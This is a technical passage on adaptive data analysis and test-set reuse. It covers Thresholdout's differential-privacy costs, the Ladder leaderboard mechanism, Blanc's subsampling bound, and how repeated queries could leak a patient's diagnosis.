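A developer whose models don't overfit learns almost nothing about the hidden set except that the two rates are close. The privacy loss therefore depends on the number of overfitted models rather than the number submitted. The total epsilon is 2B/(σn) with δ = 0, or √(32B ln(2/δ))/(σn) with a positive δ. The second formula grows only with the square root of B, but at δ = 0.00001 it gives a smaller epsilon than the first only when B is at least 98.

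For suitable settings, Dwork and colleagues prove that with high probability every answer is within a chosen error τ of the true failure rate until B models have overfitted. The number of models can grow exponentially with n, but the constants in the proof are very large. To answer 1,000 questions within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence and B = 10, their formula requires about 17 million records. If the developer had fixed all 1,000 models in advance, about 530 records would be enough without Thresholdout.

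A much smaller test set was enough in their experiment. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each, labeled every record by coin toss, and put half of the records in a hidden set. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst who combined 500 attributes, chosen by checking their correlations with the label on both sets, got a reported accuracy above 63% on the hidden set. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. When 20 attributes did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier. These runs used Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise, and less of it than the proof requires.

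Thresholdout adds a lot of noise when the test set has only 300 patients. At a total epsilon of 1 and a budget of ten, σ is 0.067, so the threshold check in step 3 alone uses noise of scale 0.27. With 10,000 records, that noise scale falls to 0.008.

### Valid scores without private records

Other methods prevent overfitting without protecting individual records. The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for contest leaderboards, announces a new score only if a submission beats the best earlier one by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. After most submissions, entrants therefore learn only that they did not clearly improve on the best score, and small gains due to luck do not change it.

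The basic Ladder adds no random noise, so it can't satisfy differential privacy in any useful sense. A developer could submit a model that scores just below the next step, change its answer for one patient and resubmit. The Ladder would report a new score only if the changed answer was correct.

Blanc (2024), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, shows that random sampling can also prevent overfitting. Suppose an analyst asks T questions, each chosen after seeing the earlier answers. Each question uses a fresh random sample of w records from a test set of n, and its answer is one of r possible values. The answers remain representative of the population if n is at least on the order of

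w · √(T · r).

Using new records for every question would take wT records. The sampling provides all the randomness, so nobody has to design noise for each kind of question.

Blanc's method estimates a failure rate by testing the model on randomly picked records and publishing the share it fails. For a given accuracy, the test set has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions, and each question needs only a small part of the set.

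But a method that keeps scores valid for new patients can still expose the patients in the test set. Blanc notes that this kind of sampling does not necessarily satisfy differential privacy at a useful strength. Suppose each question is whether a randomly chosen record belongs to a certain patient and shows a malignant tumour. A single "yes" reveals the diagnosis. If the patient has a malignant tumour, each question has a 1 in 300 chance of revealing it, and the chance rises to 50% after 208 questions.

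By Blanc's bound, those 208 answers together carry only a few bits of information about the 300 records. That is too little to cause much overfitting, but all of it can be about one patient, so an auditor who uses this method on confidential records still has to add noise to protect them.
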